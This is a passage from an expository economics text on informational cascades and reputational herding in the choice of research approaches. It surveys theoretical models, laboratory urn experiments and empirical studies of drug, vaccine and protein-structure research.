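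If directors sometimes misread what Ann did, their decisions can be even worse than if each had run a pilot. Suppose they all get the same report of her choice, and it is wrong 5 percent of the time. Copying is then right 68 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for running a pilot. They still copy if a pilot costs more than the two-point improvement is worth.

It can be useful if learning what others chose takes time or money. Early directors who don't think it's worth finding out will act on their own evidence, which later directors can then learn from.

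### Sharing the prize with followers

So far, every director who chose correctly has received the full reward. In research, followers usually share the credit or get less of it, which makes copying less attractive.

Suppose that exactly one of two approaches, A and B, works, and that three directors choose between them in turn. Those who choose the one that works split a prize equally. Each director has run a pilot, which points to the right approach 70 percent of the time. Ann and Bob have both chosen A, which reveals that both their pilots favored it. Carol's pilot favors B, which offsets one of their results and leaves A with a 70 percent chance of being right.

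If she received the full prize for being right, she would choose A. But she would have to split the prize for A three ways, so her expected share is only 0.7/3, or about 0.23. Her expected share from B is 0.30 because she would be alone there, so she chooses B. If her pilot had favored A, she would have chosen A. Others can therefore infer her pilot's result from her choice, and there is no cascade.

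Splitting the prize sometimes has a weaker effect. In an extension of his model, Banerjee gives a larger reward to the first person who finds the right option and a smaller one to everybody else. People with leads of their own may then need to see a larger crowd before they join it. But people without leads still copy, so the crowd can eventually grow large enough that everybody joins. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) finds that herds become impossible if crowding can lower the payoff from every choice far enough. Even then, people may not learn the truth, because they may switch to less crowded options regardless of their own evidence.

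Copying in a cascade therefore differs from the crowding that Dasgupta and Maskin found in research races. Competing firms can crowd onto one approach even if they choose at the same time and have the same evidence. A cascade occurs only if some people choose before others and have evidence that the others can't see. Publishing all the evidence would prevent a cascade, but firms could still crowd onto the approach that the evidence favored.

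### Collecting judgments before revealing choices

One way to prevent a cascade is to collect people's judgments before they learn what others have chosen. Both 1992 papers consider having the first several people choose without seeing one another's choices, then showing all of those choices to everyone else. Banerjee proves that this makes people better off on average in a large enough group, provided nobody knows in advance who will choose early.

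If the first nine directors chose without seeing one another's decisions, each would be right 70 percent of the time, down from an average of about 79 percent when they choose in sequence. The tenth director, who sees all nine choices, would be right about 90 percent of the time. If the nine had split five to four, she would follow her own pilot, and her choice would reveal its result to later directors. Directors far down the line would be right almost 94 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent if everyone chose in sequence. It would take the improved accuracy of ten later directors to offset the extra mistakes among the first nine.

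A funder can avoid most of this loss by asking directors for their judgments before they commit. Nine directors could each submit a private assessment of the approach, see all nine, and then decide. If the assessments were honest and reflected their pilots, all nine directors would be right about 90 percent of the time. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggested that a doctor giving a second opinion should not be told the first.

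Organizations can also reduce copying in internal decisions by collecting recommendations separately. In a model by Khanna and Slezak, also described in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, employees who announce their recommendations in turn tend to copy one another and put less effort into finding evidence. If they report separately to a manager, they have to rely on their own evidence, as long as the company can cheaply keep them from talking first.

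Independent judgments make a group more likely to identify the best approach, but they don't give its members a reason to work on different approaches. If all nine directors adopt the approach that most of them judged best, their projects will be just as similar as in a cascade.

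## Copying to protect a reputation

Carol copied Ann and Bob because copying made her more likely to be right. A manager who invests other people's money may also copy to protect their reputation. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their standing in the labor market may imitate each other and ignore their own substantive evidence. This can be rational for the managers but inefficient for society.

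### Sharing the blame

In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest in a project. Each has a private signal about whether the project is good. Suppose half of all managers are able and get signals that are right 90 percent of the time, while the others' signals are right 50 percent of the time. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Evaluators, who represent the labor market, see both choices and later learn whether the project was good. They then revise their estimates of each manager's ability, and the managers care only about these estimates.

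Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes able managers as observing "a piece of the same truth", while the others observe unrelated noise. An event that no competent person could have foreseen therefore misleads all the able managers at once. As a result, a shared mistake damages a manager's reputation less than a mistake made alone.

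Suppose the project starts with an even chance of being good, and two able managers always get the same signal. If evaluators assume that both managers followed their signals, they estimate the chance that the second manager is able as follows.

| Second manager's choice | If it was right | If it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 66% | 33% |
| Different from the first manager's | 60% | 7% |

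If the first manager invests and the second gets a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, and the project again has an even chance of being good. The second manager still invests, because she can expect an estimate of almost 50 percent if she does and 33 percent if she refuses.

Evaluators can work this out too, so they expect her to copy. They learn nothing from her choice, and their estimate stays at 50 percent. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability. They add that it also protects the first manager, but evaluators who expected the copying would learn nothing about him from it. Any later managers also copy the first, so the whole group's choice depends on one signal.

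The model predicts only that the second manager's choice reveals nothing. She has no stake in the profits, so she could just as well always do the opposite of the first manager, as Moreno de Barreda points out. Scharfstein and Stein ruled this out by assuming that managers whose choices reveal nothing choose whatever looks more profitable given the public evidence.

### Why correlated errors are seldom needed

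Scharfstein and Stein thought that their result required able managers' errors to be correlated. If the errors are independent, evaluators learn nothing directly about the second manager's ability from the first manager's choice. They put the chance that she is able at 64 percent if she was right and 17 percent if she was wrong, whether or not the first manager made the same choice. When the two managers' signals cancel out and leave an even chance that the investment will succeed, she is indifferent between investing and refusing, so she may as well follow her own signal.

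Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this indifference holds only if able managers get good signals exactly as often as the others do, which is another of Scharfstein and Stein's assumptions. In the example, this is true only if the project's initial chance of success is exactly 50 percent. Even then, it fails for the second manager, because the first manager's choice has changed the odds.

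Suppose instead that the project starts with a 60 percent chance of being good, and that errors are independent. The first manager follows his signal, so if he invests, everyone can infer that it was good, and the project's chance rises to about 78 percent. Signals are only 70 percent accurate on average, so if the second manager gets a bad one, the chance falls back to 60 percent, which is still above one half. Investing then gives her an expected estimate of 45 percent (0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 17), and refusing gives her 36 percent, so she invests whatever her signal is.

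Her employer may lose money as a result. If a good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 2, the first manager's investment earns 0.33 on average, while the second manager's investment despite a bad signal loses 0.2 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2). An owner with the same evidence would refuse, because the project is worth funding only if its chance of being good is above two in three. The manager invests because evaluators care about whether she was right, and investing makes that more likely.

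In reputational herding, people copy to protect their reputations, whereas in an informational cascade they copy because it serves their own aims. An outside observer may be unable to tell the two apart. If the possible gain and loss were the same size, an owner would invest whenever the chance of success was above one half, and Ottaviani and Sørensen note that both kinds of herding would then lead to the same choices. Concern for reputation can also help others learn. When the signals cancel out, an owner might copy because the possible gain is large, while a manager in the knife-edge case would follow her own signal and so reveal it to others.

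In a longer line of managers, a herd is certain to form eventually. With the numbers above, one good signal at the start is enough to create a herd in favor of the project, while a herd against it takes two bad signals. If the project is bad, the managers still end up investing in it 38 percent of the time.

Correlated errors strengthen the incentive to copy. If able managers always got the same signal, the second manager's advantage from investing despite a bad signal would grow from about 10 percentage points to 25.

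Managers may copy even when they think a project is probably bad. Ottaviani and Sørensen add a third kind of signal, an inconclusive one that able managers and others receive equally often. Suppose a fifth of signals are inconclusive, the project starts with an even chance of being good, errors are independent, and a first manager with an inconclusive signal flips a coin. If he invests, a second manager with a bad signal puts the chance that the project is good at 45 percent but still invests to protect his reputation. If evaluators expected managers with inconclusive signals to follow the first manager, they would conclude that a manager who wrongly refused had received a misleading signal, while one who wrongly invested might only have received an inconclusive one.

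Herding does require correlated errors when the two managers are considering unrelated projects. The first manager's choice then gives the second no information about her own project, so she has a reason to copy him only if observers take agreement itself as a sign of ability.

### Managers who know how good they are

Managers often have some idea of their own ability, and this can make them more willing to disagree. Suppose again that the project starts with an even chance and errors are independent. An able manager's signal agrees with the first manager's 66 percent of the time, and a less able manager's agrees 50 percent of the time, so disagreement suggests lower ability. A second manager with private reasons to think she is probably able may still disagree. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's analysis, she copies if she puts her chance of being able below 60 percent. If able managers always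 got the same signal, that threshold would be 67 percent.

If managers know how able they are, some of them disagree too often. If the public evidence gives a project a 78 percent chance of being good, an able manager with a bad signal rightly refuses it. A less able manager knows that her signal is worthless, so she should always invest. But if all less able managers did so, only able managers would ever refuse, and anyone who refused would look able. In equilibrium, the less able managers therefore refuse about 20 percent of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this inefficient disagreement "antiherding".

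*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* finds in its model that managers with a high reputation are less likely to herd. They have more confidence in their signals, and a bad outcome harms them less.

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) studies a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information, but eventually she becomes too conservative and won't change her investments when new information arrives.

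To see why, suppose a project normally gets $10 million, and a manager's new evidence suggests that it should get $20 million. If her evidence is very reliable, she should raise the budget to, say, $18 million. If it is weak, she should raise it to $12 million. People who see only the budget will take a large change as a sign of reliable evidence, so a manager with weak evidence raises it too much. A few years later, a large change would suggest that her earlier evidence had been poor, so she changes the budget too little or not at all. If managers have different evidence, their budgets would therefore differ too much early on and stay different after the reasons for the differences had gone.

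### The safety of a common method

Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) explains why managers might all use a standard method even when a better one is available. Luck affects all users of the standard method in much the same way, so evaluators can compare those managers with one another and judge their ability more accurately than they can judge an innovator's.

Suppose a company dismisses any manager who scores below 50. With the standard method, a manager's score equals her ability, because evaluators remove the effect of luck by comparing her with the other managers. A new method adds 5 points to her score, but luck also raises or lowers it by 20 points, and evaluators cannot separate that luck from her ability.

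| Manager's ability | Score with the standard method | Possible scores with the new method | Chance of dismissal: standard | Chance of dismissal: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 25 or 65 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 | 60 | 45 or 85 | 0% | 50% |
| 90 | 90 | 75 or 115 | 0% | 0% |

The middle manager keeps to the standard method, although the new one is better on average. The weakest manager would lose her job under an accurate comparison, so she can keep it only if her ability is measured badly. The strongest can use the new method without risk. Zwiebel's model likewise predicts that managers of very high and very low ability innovate more often than average ones.

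Here, people copy if many others use the standard method and a poor score leads to a sudden drop in pay or the loss of a job. Nobody needs to go first, unlike in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

Pay can also encourage copying. In a model by Maug and Naik that Bikhchandani and Sharma describe, an investor's pay rises with her own returns and falls with the returns of a benchmark, such as a group of other investors. She moves her portfolio closer to the benchmark than she would if investing her own money. Her employer may still prefer this contract because comparing her returns with the benchmark helps the employer judge whether she has worked hard.

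### Being the only one who was right

Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when no other expert is able. In their model, the second expert always opposes the first if being the only able expert is valuable enough. Otherwise, herding may result.

The table of shared and lone mistakes shows roughly how large the premium has to be. With an even starting chance and correlated errors, a second manager whose signal contradicts the first manager's choice will copy him unless being the only able manager is worth about twice as much as being one of two. Above that level she follows her own signal, as an owner who wants her evidence would prefer. In Effinger and Polborn's result, an expert can go further and always oppose her predecessor, which reveals as little of her own evidence as always copying. But two organizations that always disagree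 will at least try different approaches.

Competition for reputation doesn't always have this effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006, *Reputational cheap talk*) model experts who report at the same time and whose errors are independent. Even if these experts care about how able they seem relative to the others, they behave exactly as if they cared only about their own reputations, because an expert's report doesn't change the others' reputations on average.

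The result does not cover a contest in which the person with the highest reputation takes everything. In such a contest, the incentive to differ can be extreme. Suppose nine managers have invested, the tenth has yet to choose, and only the one with the best record will be promoted, with ties broken at random. If the tenth manager invests too, her chance of promotion is 10 percent. If she refuses, she is promoted whenever the nine are wrong. In the example with a 60 percent starting chance, the first manager had a good signal and the rest copied him. Even if the tenth manager's own signal is also good, there is still an 11 percent chance that the project is bad, so she would refuse.

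*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* also finds that decision-makers who want a good reputation contradict public information too often. Some avoid advisers even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome may distort their recommendations because they expect the decision-maker to go against the evidence.

### What evaluators can see

How reputation affects managers' choices depends heavily on whether evaluators ever learn how a project turned out. Suppose they don't, and the project starts with a 60 percent chance of being good. An able manager gets a good signal 58 percent of the time, and the others get one 50 percent of the time. If all managers followed their signals, evaluators would give a manager who invested a 54 percent chance of being able, and one who refused a 46 percent chance. Every manager would therefore invest, and evaluators would learn nothing from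 anyone's choice. Similarly, if evaluators can see only whether a manager agreed with someone else, agreement is their best evidence of ability.

Scharfstein and Stein assume that evaluators find out whether a project was good even if nobody invested in it. This is plausible for a publicly traded stock, but the outcomes of rejected projects are often unknown. A research approach that nobody tries, for example, produces no results.

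Hidden outcomes do not always lead to conformity, however. In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers exaggerate even though evaluators never learn the outcomes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain that able people who know their ability tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so an extreme choice can look like a sign of ability. Experts who don't know their ability tend to lean toward what everybody already expected, because an extreme prediction is more likely to look like the result of a noisy signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that a rational evaluator will discount such distortions, so the experts can convey only part of what they know, such as whether they expect a result above or below the average.

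Evaluators who see every outcome may still have trouble telling bad luck from a bad decision. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* models managers who put off closing failing projects because closing one looks bad. When a common shock forces some projects to close, managers whose projects were already failing close theirs too, to blend in. These failing "living dead" projects accumulate between shocks, so even a tiny shock can lead to a wave of closures. Organizations can thus keep similar projects going, and then drop them together, without learning anything new about the approach.

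### Judging managers differently

These models assume that a manager cannot prove what her signal was. If evaluators can inspect the pilot results behind a decision, they need not guess her evidence from her choice, and she has less to gain from distorting that choice. Inspection would help most in research, where much of the evidence can be written down.

When managers cannot prove what they know, collecting their recommendations separately helps, as it does against cascades. In the example with a 60 percent starting chance, each manager would then report her signal honestly, whether or not errors are correlated. The second manager's employer gains an average of 0.14 if she decides after seeing the first manager's choice, 0.18 if she decides without seeing it, and 0.22 if the employer collects both recommendations in private and makes the decision itself. Collecting recommendations separately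 would not work if the starting chance were above 70 percent, because even the first manager would then recommend the project regardless of her signal.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show that an employer can also restore honesty with suitable payments, and that these may cost less if they depend on the outcome. Suppose the project gains $1 million or loses $2 million, errors are independent, and being known as able is worth $1 million more to a manager than being known as less able. After the first manager has invested, a bonus of about $240,000 for correctly refusing would make the second manager follow her signal. It would cost the employer about $37,000 on average and prevent an average loss of $78,000. A share in the project's profits and losses would need to be about 48 percent to have the same effect. If the bonus were above about $3.4 million, she would refuse even on a good signal.

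Employers may need to pay managers for gathering evidence as well as for using it. *The Consequences of Endogenizing Information for Herd Behavior* finds that herding disappears if managers have to make an effort to become informed. But one manager may then leave the work to the other, as Bob left it to Ann when pilot studies cost money. The employer would still lose evidence, because the first manager would not gather any.

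Zwiebel's model suggests that employers should be more patient with people who try unusual methods. Suppose the company judged its middle manager on her average score over four projects with the new method, and her luck on each was independent. She would fall below 50 only if she was unlucky all four times, so her risk of dismissal would drop from one in two to one in sixteen.

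## What laboratory experiments show about copying

Outsiders can seldom tell whether someone copied others, because they don't know what private evidence that person had. In an experiment, economists hand out the private evidence, so they can see when a participant acts against it. Anderson and Holt (1997) tested informational cascades this way in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*.

### Guessing the urn

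Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using and earned money if they were right. Each privately saw one draw, which pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time, and then announced a guess to everybody. As in the model with Ann, Bob and Carol, the third participant should ignore her own draw if the first two guesses agree. In theory, a fifth of cascades will be wrong when draws are this accurate.

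Cascades formed in most rounds where early guesses made them possible. But each round had only six guesses, so a cascade didn't have to last long. When participants' own draws contradicted the cascade, they followed the draw more than a quarter of the time.

Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, ran much longer rounds with students at Caltech and UCLA. Each round had 20 or 40 guesses. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one paid 10 cents. At least one cascade began in each of the 322 rounds, but only 25 rounds had a cascade that lasted to the end.

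| Accuracy of each draw | Guesses per round | Rounds | Rounds with an unbroken cascade | Average cascades per round | Average length of a cascade, in guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 in 9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 in 9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 in 9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

In theory, each round should have had a single cascade, lasting about 17 guesses in the shorter rounds and 37 in the longer ones.

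Of the participants who broke a cascade, 84 percent had a draw that contradicted it, so later participants could learn from the break. When a wrong cascade broke and another formed, the new one was correct more than 21 percent of the time, while correct cascades gave way to wrong ones less than 6 percent of the time. Cascades therefore tended to correct themselves, but slowly, because most wrong cascades that broke and formed again did so on the same wrong urn.

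Goeree and colleagues estimate that participants treated their own draw as if it were 2.46 draws. Suppose draws are right two thirds of the time, and Ann and Bob have both guessed urn A. If their guesses reflect their draws, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of A. Carol's draw points to B, which should halve the odds to 2 to 1, so she should still guess A. If she counts her draw 2.46 times, she instead divides the odds by 5.5, puts the chance of A at 42 percent, and guesses B. She is more likely to be wrong than if she had copied, but the others can now learn from her draw.

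This mistake helps a group that needs only one member to be right, as a research portfolio often does. Everybody guessed wrong in only two of the 322 rounds. If participants had behaved like Ann, Bob and Carol in the model, everybody would have guessed wrong whenever the first two draws were misleading, which we would expect in about 51 rounds.

Cascades may be more stable when each person's evidence is stronger. In one extra session, where draws were right 75 percent of the time, 28 of 30 rounds had an unbroken cascade. With draws this accurate, if Carol saw two matching guesses that contradicted her own draw, she would be right 75 percent of the time by copying them, compared with 67 percent in the example above. Following her own draw would therefore reduce her accuracy more.

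### How much evidence it takes to change people's minds

In a cascade experiment, a participant who wants to be right should go against her own draw whenever doing so would be right more than half the time. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 of these experiments and found that participants usually went against their own draw only when that would be right at least 68 percent of the time. When following others was the better choice, they earned 53 percent of the possible payoff, little more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

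Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue in a comment on Weizsäcker's paper that it overstates the problem. Weizsäcker estimated the value of following others partly from the draws that occurred, but participants could know only the true odds. In a situation that came up just a few times, a run of misleading draws could make following others look better than participants had reason to expect. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tested the method on hypothetical players who understood one another's behavior and made only occasional mistakes. These players followed others 88 percent of the time when that was the better choice, but the estimate from Weizsäcker's method was 61 percent.

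They then used the true odds to analyze 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, mostly from the same experiments. The threshold fell from 68 to 61 percent. Participants followed others 60 percent of the time when that was the better choice, and followed their own draw 92 percent of the time when that was better.

The difference between the two thresholds matters even in the simplest cascade. If each draw is right two thirds of the time, Carol would be right 67 percent of the time if she copied Ann and Bob against her own draw. A typical participant would copy them if the threshold were 61 percent, but not if it were 68 percent.

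Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also found that when participants should have followed others, they earned 87 percent of what the better choice would have paid. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if the better choice is right 67 percent of the time, a coin toss earns 75 percent of what it pays. The same three economists ran another experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias toward one's own draw nearly disappeared. They had recommended experiments that give participants plenty of practice, which researchers rarely get when choosing what to work on.

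### Copying too much

People don't always overweight their own evidence. In March and Ziegelmeyer's *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018), seven participants guessed publicly in turn, with private signals that were right two thirds of the time. Eight others saw these guesses and made their own in private. Some of the eight had signals that were right six times in seven.

Participants with the better signals should always have followed them. A long run of identical public guesses carries no more information than two of the weaker signals, because everyone after the first two may be copying. Two weaker signals give odds of 4 to 1, and the better signal gives odds of 6 to 1 the other way. One answer was slightly more likely from the start, but not by enough to change this. Still, the average participant abandoned her better signal when public guesses against it outnumbered those for it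 by at least four. Someone who mistook four copied guesses for independent signals would calculate odds of 16 to 1 from them and do the same. Participants with the better signals would have earned more if they had never seen the others' guesses.

Participants with poor signals, which were right only 57 percent of the time, relied on them too much. Some people learned well from others, some conformed too readily and some dissented too readily, in almost equal numbers.

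March and Ziegelmeyer ran three more experiments to find the causes. In one, participants saw the others' signals directly, so they couldn't mistake copies for independent evidence. On average, they still gave the public evidence too much weight and abandoned good signals too readily. They did so even more readily when they had to infer the others' signals from guesses made by a computer that played rationally. The excessive trust in weaker signals arose mainly because participants underestimated how much attention the public guessers paid to their own signals.

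People more easily mistake copies for independent evidence when several of them choose at once. Suppose people guess in groups of four, one group after another. Each person holds a private number and tries to guess the sum of her own number and those of everyone in earlier groups. The first four announce their own numbers, and each of the next four adds those to her own. If someone in the third group adds up the second group's guesses, she counts the first group's numbers four times, so she has to subtract them three times. March and Ziegelmeyer describe an experiment in which each group saw the previous group's choices, and participants often failed to make this kind of correction.

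A few people's mistakes can also harm everyone who learns from them. Weizsäcker (2013), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, describes a simpler task in which people chose one at a time. Three quarters of participants behaved as theory predicts, but the group as a whole gained less than a fifth of what it could have by learning from others. Presumably the remaining participants' mistakes misled those who chose later.

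### Copying when everyone has the same evidence

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) found that participants made the best choice more often when they could see what others had chosen. Participants chose repeatedly, in one setting with access to a public data set and in another with access to the same data and everyone's past choices. Because everyone could see the same data, other people's choices contained no additional evidence, and a perfectly rational person would have gained nothing from seeing them.

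The likely reason is that some people interpret data better than others, and imitation spreads their conclusions. Researchers who read the same papers may benefit from copying for the same reason. But even if copying improves each researcher's choice, it may not improve the overall portfolio of projects, because everyone may end up on the same approach, like the searchers in Nakajima's example who all opened the most likely box.

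### When nobody sees the refusals

In most of these experiments, participants could see every earlier choice. In research, it is usually easier to find out who took up an approach than who considered and rejected it. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck recreated this situation in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. Participants decided in turn whether to invest, and saw only how many people before them had invested. They didn't know how many had declined or their own place in the order.

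In this setting, theory predicts that participants with a good signal will always invest, since seeing few earlier investments may only mean that they are near the front of the sequence. But participants with good signals sometimes refused to invest. Participants also invested despite bad signals, though less often than theory predicts. A research approach could therefore remain neglected because people take the lack of activity as evidence against it.

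### When following others costs more

In a financial market, copying becomes more expensive as more people do it. Cipriani and Guarino (2005), in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, studied this with 216 students in New York and London. The students took turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private signal about its value that was right 70 percent of the time.

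In one version of the experiment, the price stayed at 50. After two purchases, a trader with a bad signal should still value the asset at 70, so she should ignore her signal and buy. In another version, the price rose to about 84 after the same two purchases. The asset was still worth 70 to her, so she should follow her signal and sell. The students herded much less often when the price could move. But some refused to trade, and others ignored their signals to trade against the market, which theory doesn't predict.

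Cipriani and Guarino later repeated the experiment with financial professionals, who also seldom herded when the price adjusted to trades. In a second version, it was uncertain whether anything had happened to change the asset's value. Herding can be rational in that case, because the price reacts to trades more slowly than an informed trader's own estimate does. The professionals herded more, but less than theory predicts.

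Research approaches have no market price, but having to share the credit also discourages copying. It does so less precisely, because the price in the experiment rose by exactly as much as earlier trades justified, whereas the credit from a crowded approach may fall by much more or much less than earlier researchers' choices justify.

### Reputation and races

The experiments described here provide little evidence about herding that comes from concern for reputation. The cascade experiments mostly paid people for being right, and nobody judged their ability. Cipriani and Guarino explicitly set aside reputational herding. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, extended the urn experiment to rules that reward conformity, but this isn't a full test of the two-manager model, in which managers benefit from agreeing only because evaluators take agreement as a sign of ability. A direct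 test would need other participants to watch the managers' choices and decide whom to reward.

Laboratory experiments provide little evidence about whether rivals choose approaches that are too alike. Experiments on patent races have mostly tested how hard people compete. In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, pairs of participants raced to accumulate enough knowledge to win a prize, choosing no, low or high investment in each period. They invested most when they were tied and least when they were behind. Both participants in a pair had to follow the same path to the prize, so they couldn't choose different approaches.

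Kassab and Xie also mention an experiment by Sbriglia and Hey in which competitors bought trials to find a combination of letters. This task is closer to choosing where to search, but Kassab and Xie note that such tasks are too complex to give clear theoretical predictions. The earlier example with two firms and two approaches would be simple enough to test by varying how much of the prize the winners keep when they tie.

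### From urns to research projects

The urn experiments show that people often trust their own evidence more than they should. This makes cascades weaker than theory predicts, but mistakes still spread. It is less clear how strong either tendency is among experts choosing projects that last for months.

The participants knew exactly how reliable their signals were, but researchers have to estimate this. That matters because people in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment trusted weak evidence too much and strong evidence too little. A laboratory with an unusually convincing unpublished result may therefore abandon its approach too easily when many others have chosen a different one, while a laboratory with a weak pilot study may be too reluctant to switch.

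Experts also talk to each other, which experimenters usually prevented their participants from doing. When experts explain their reasons, they can reveal who was copying. But if ten researchers repeat an argument they all heard from the same person, a listener may still treat it as ten independent pieces of evidence.

A wrong guess in Goeree and colleagues' experiment cost students 90 cents, and they needed no preparation to guess against the majority. A laboratory that leaves a popular approach may need new staff, skills and equipment, so cascades in research could last longer than they did in the experiment. But a laboratory has months to gather more evidence and change course, while the students guessed once per round after seeing a single draw. The students also learned which urn was correct at the end of each round, whereas researchers may wait years to find out which approach was right.

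## What data on firms, scientists and investors show

In the urn experiments, economists controlled the private evidence each participant saw. They cannot do this with real organizations, so they seldom know whether similar choices came from copying or from shared evidence.

Even very high agreement between organizations is weak evidence that one is copying another. Suppose two companies read the same report, which recommends one of two approaches, and each independently follows its advice 90 percent of the time. They will make the same choice 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although neither knows what the other has done. Statisticians cannot fully adjust for such shared information, because much of what specialists know is never recorded in a data set. Bikhchandani and Sharma cite the economist Charles Manski, who argued that better statistical methods cannot solve this *identification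 problem*, because data on choices alone usually fit several plausible explanations.

A study can show that organizations respond to one another only if something changed what some of them did, or seemed to believe, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the project. Showing that their projects are too similar also requires an estimate of what a planner would have chosen. Most studies of research can show only that projects are concentrated, and concentration may be right if the alternatives are poor.

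### Vaccines and quicker drugs

In *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) studied 347 COVID-19 projects that companies started before governments began to subsidize vaccines heavily. Only 81 were vaccines. Vaccines made up 46 percent of new projects before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11, 2020, and 19 percent after it. Inexperienced companies were entering after the declaration, but the share of experienced companies choosing a vaccine also fell, from 76 to 51 percent.

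A race can draw companies toward a quicker but less valuable project. In an example from the paper, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug treatment 6, and whichever comes second loses half its value. Together they are worth 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does. But the drug is quicker to develop. A company with many competitors has little chance of also making the second invention, so it mostly wants to make the first one, whichever that is. The drug therefore becomes more attractive as more companies enter.

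Assuming that each company chose the more profitable project, Bryan and colleagues inferred from these choices how much companies expected a vaccine to be worth. They calculated that a planner with the same companies would have put about 140 of them on vaccines instead of 81. Racing explains only about 6 of the 60 missing vaccine projects. The rest are missing because a company bears the full cost of developing a vaccine but receives only part of its value to the public.

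The estimate of 60 depends heavily on Bryan and colleagues' assumption that an invention is worth 2.7 times as much to the public as to its inventor. They got this figure by treating what patients would pay for treatment as proportional to their income. If the two values were equal, the planner would choose almost exactly as many vaccine projects as companies did.

The effect of racing depends on how much competition companies expect. If all of them had expected new rivals to arrive as fast as they did after March 11, only 108 would have chosen vaccines, even if inventors received the full public value. Racing would then have reduced the number of vaccine projects by 33 instead of 6. Racing also had a larger effect on the choice between new compounds and repurposed drugs. A planner would have moved 28 companies to new compounds, and racing explains about a third of that difference.

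Bryan and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which companies ignored future competition, and it fit the data much worse. This supports the view that companies were racing their rivals rather than ignoring them. But the researchers did not test whether companies learned from one another's choices, for example by concluding that drugs were more promising after seeing many others develop them.

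They found that subsidizing the start of vaccine projects could correct the imbalance for a little over a third of what a large enough prize would cost.

### Why drug companies avoid novel molecules

Companies can also choose familiar projects because they fear running out of money. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured how much each new drug candidate resembled earlier ones. For each pair of molecules, they calculated the fraction of all the chemical fragments that appeared in both. Two molecules with ten fragments each and nine in common score 9/11, or about 0.82, the same as Mevacor and Zocor, two heart drugs that US regulators approved four years apart. More than 15 percent of new candidates scored above 0.8 against an earlier one.

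A drug candidate one standard deviation more novel than others for the same disease was 24 percent less likely to win approval, but its patents were worth about 10 percent more. The value of these early patents already reflects the risk of failure, so novel drugs look like better investments on average. Companies might still avoid them because good novel candidates are scarce, or because a failure could leave them short of cash.

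To test the second explanation, Krieger and colleagues used a 2003 US law under which Medicare would help older people pay for prescription drugs. Two companies might each sell one drug for older people and one for children. The first company's patent on the drug for older people has many years left, while its patent on the children's drug will soon expire. The second company is in the reverse position. The first company gains more from the law, but we can't infer from this which company has better research ideas.

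Companies that gained more in this way later developed more drugs, and the increase came from novel ones. The novel drugs included some for children, so the companies were not just responding to higher demand from older people. Among publicly traded companies, those with little cash responded strongly, while those with plenty did not respond.

This is good evidence that financial risk makes companies too cautious, because extra cash should not change which projects are worth doing. But we can't infer from it how much novelty would be best. The scores compare each drug with earlier ones rather than with rivals' current projects, and chemically different drugs can work in much the same way. Companies can also avoid risk without copying anyone.

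The results support Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that unusual projects succeed less often, but this disadvantage may be too small to make rivals choose similar projects. About one in ten drug candidates wins approval. In the earlier model of two firms that split the prize if both succeed, a firm would leave a shared approach with a 10 percent chance of success for any independent one with a chance above about 5.3 percent. An approach 24 percent less likely to succeed would still have a 7.6 percent chance, so the firms would choose different approaches.

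Rivals can also benefit from a company's novel drug. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) reports that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later. Like the scientists in Mandler's model who stay in an established field, a company that ignores what others will learn from its work has too little reason to try something new.

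### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records the date and objective measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations a protein's structure would receive, using facts that researchers knew before they began, such as how many papers already discussed the protein. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

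Teams were 60 percent more likely to race each other on the more promising proteins, although the difference was only 4 percentage points. They also finished these proteins more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

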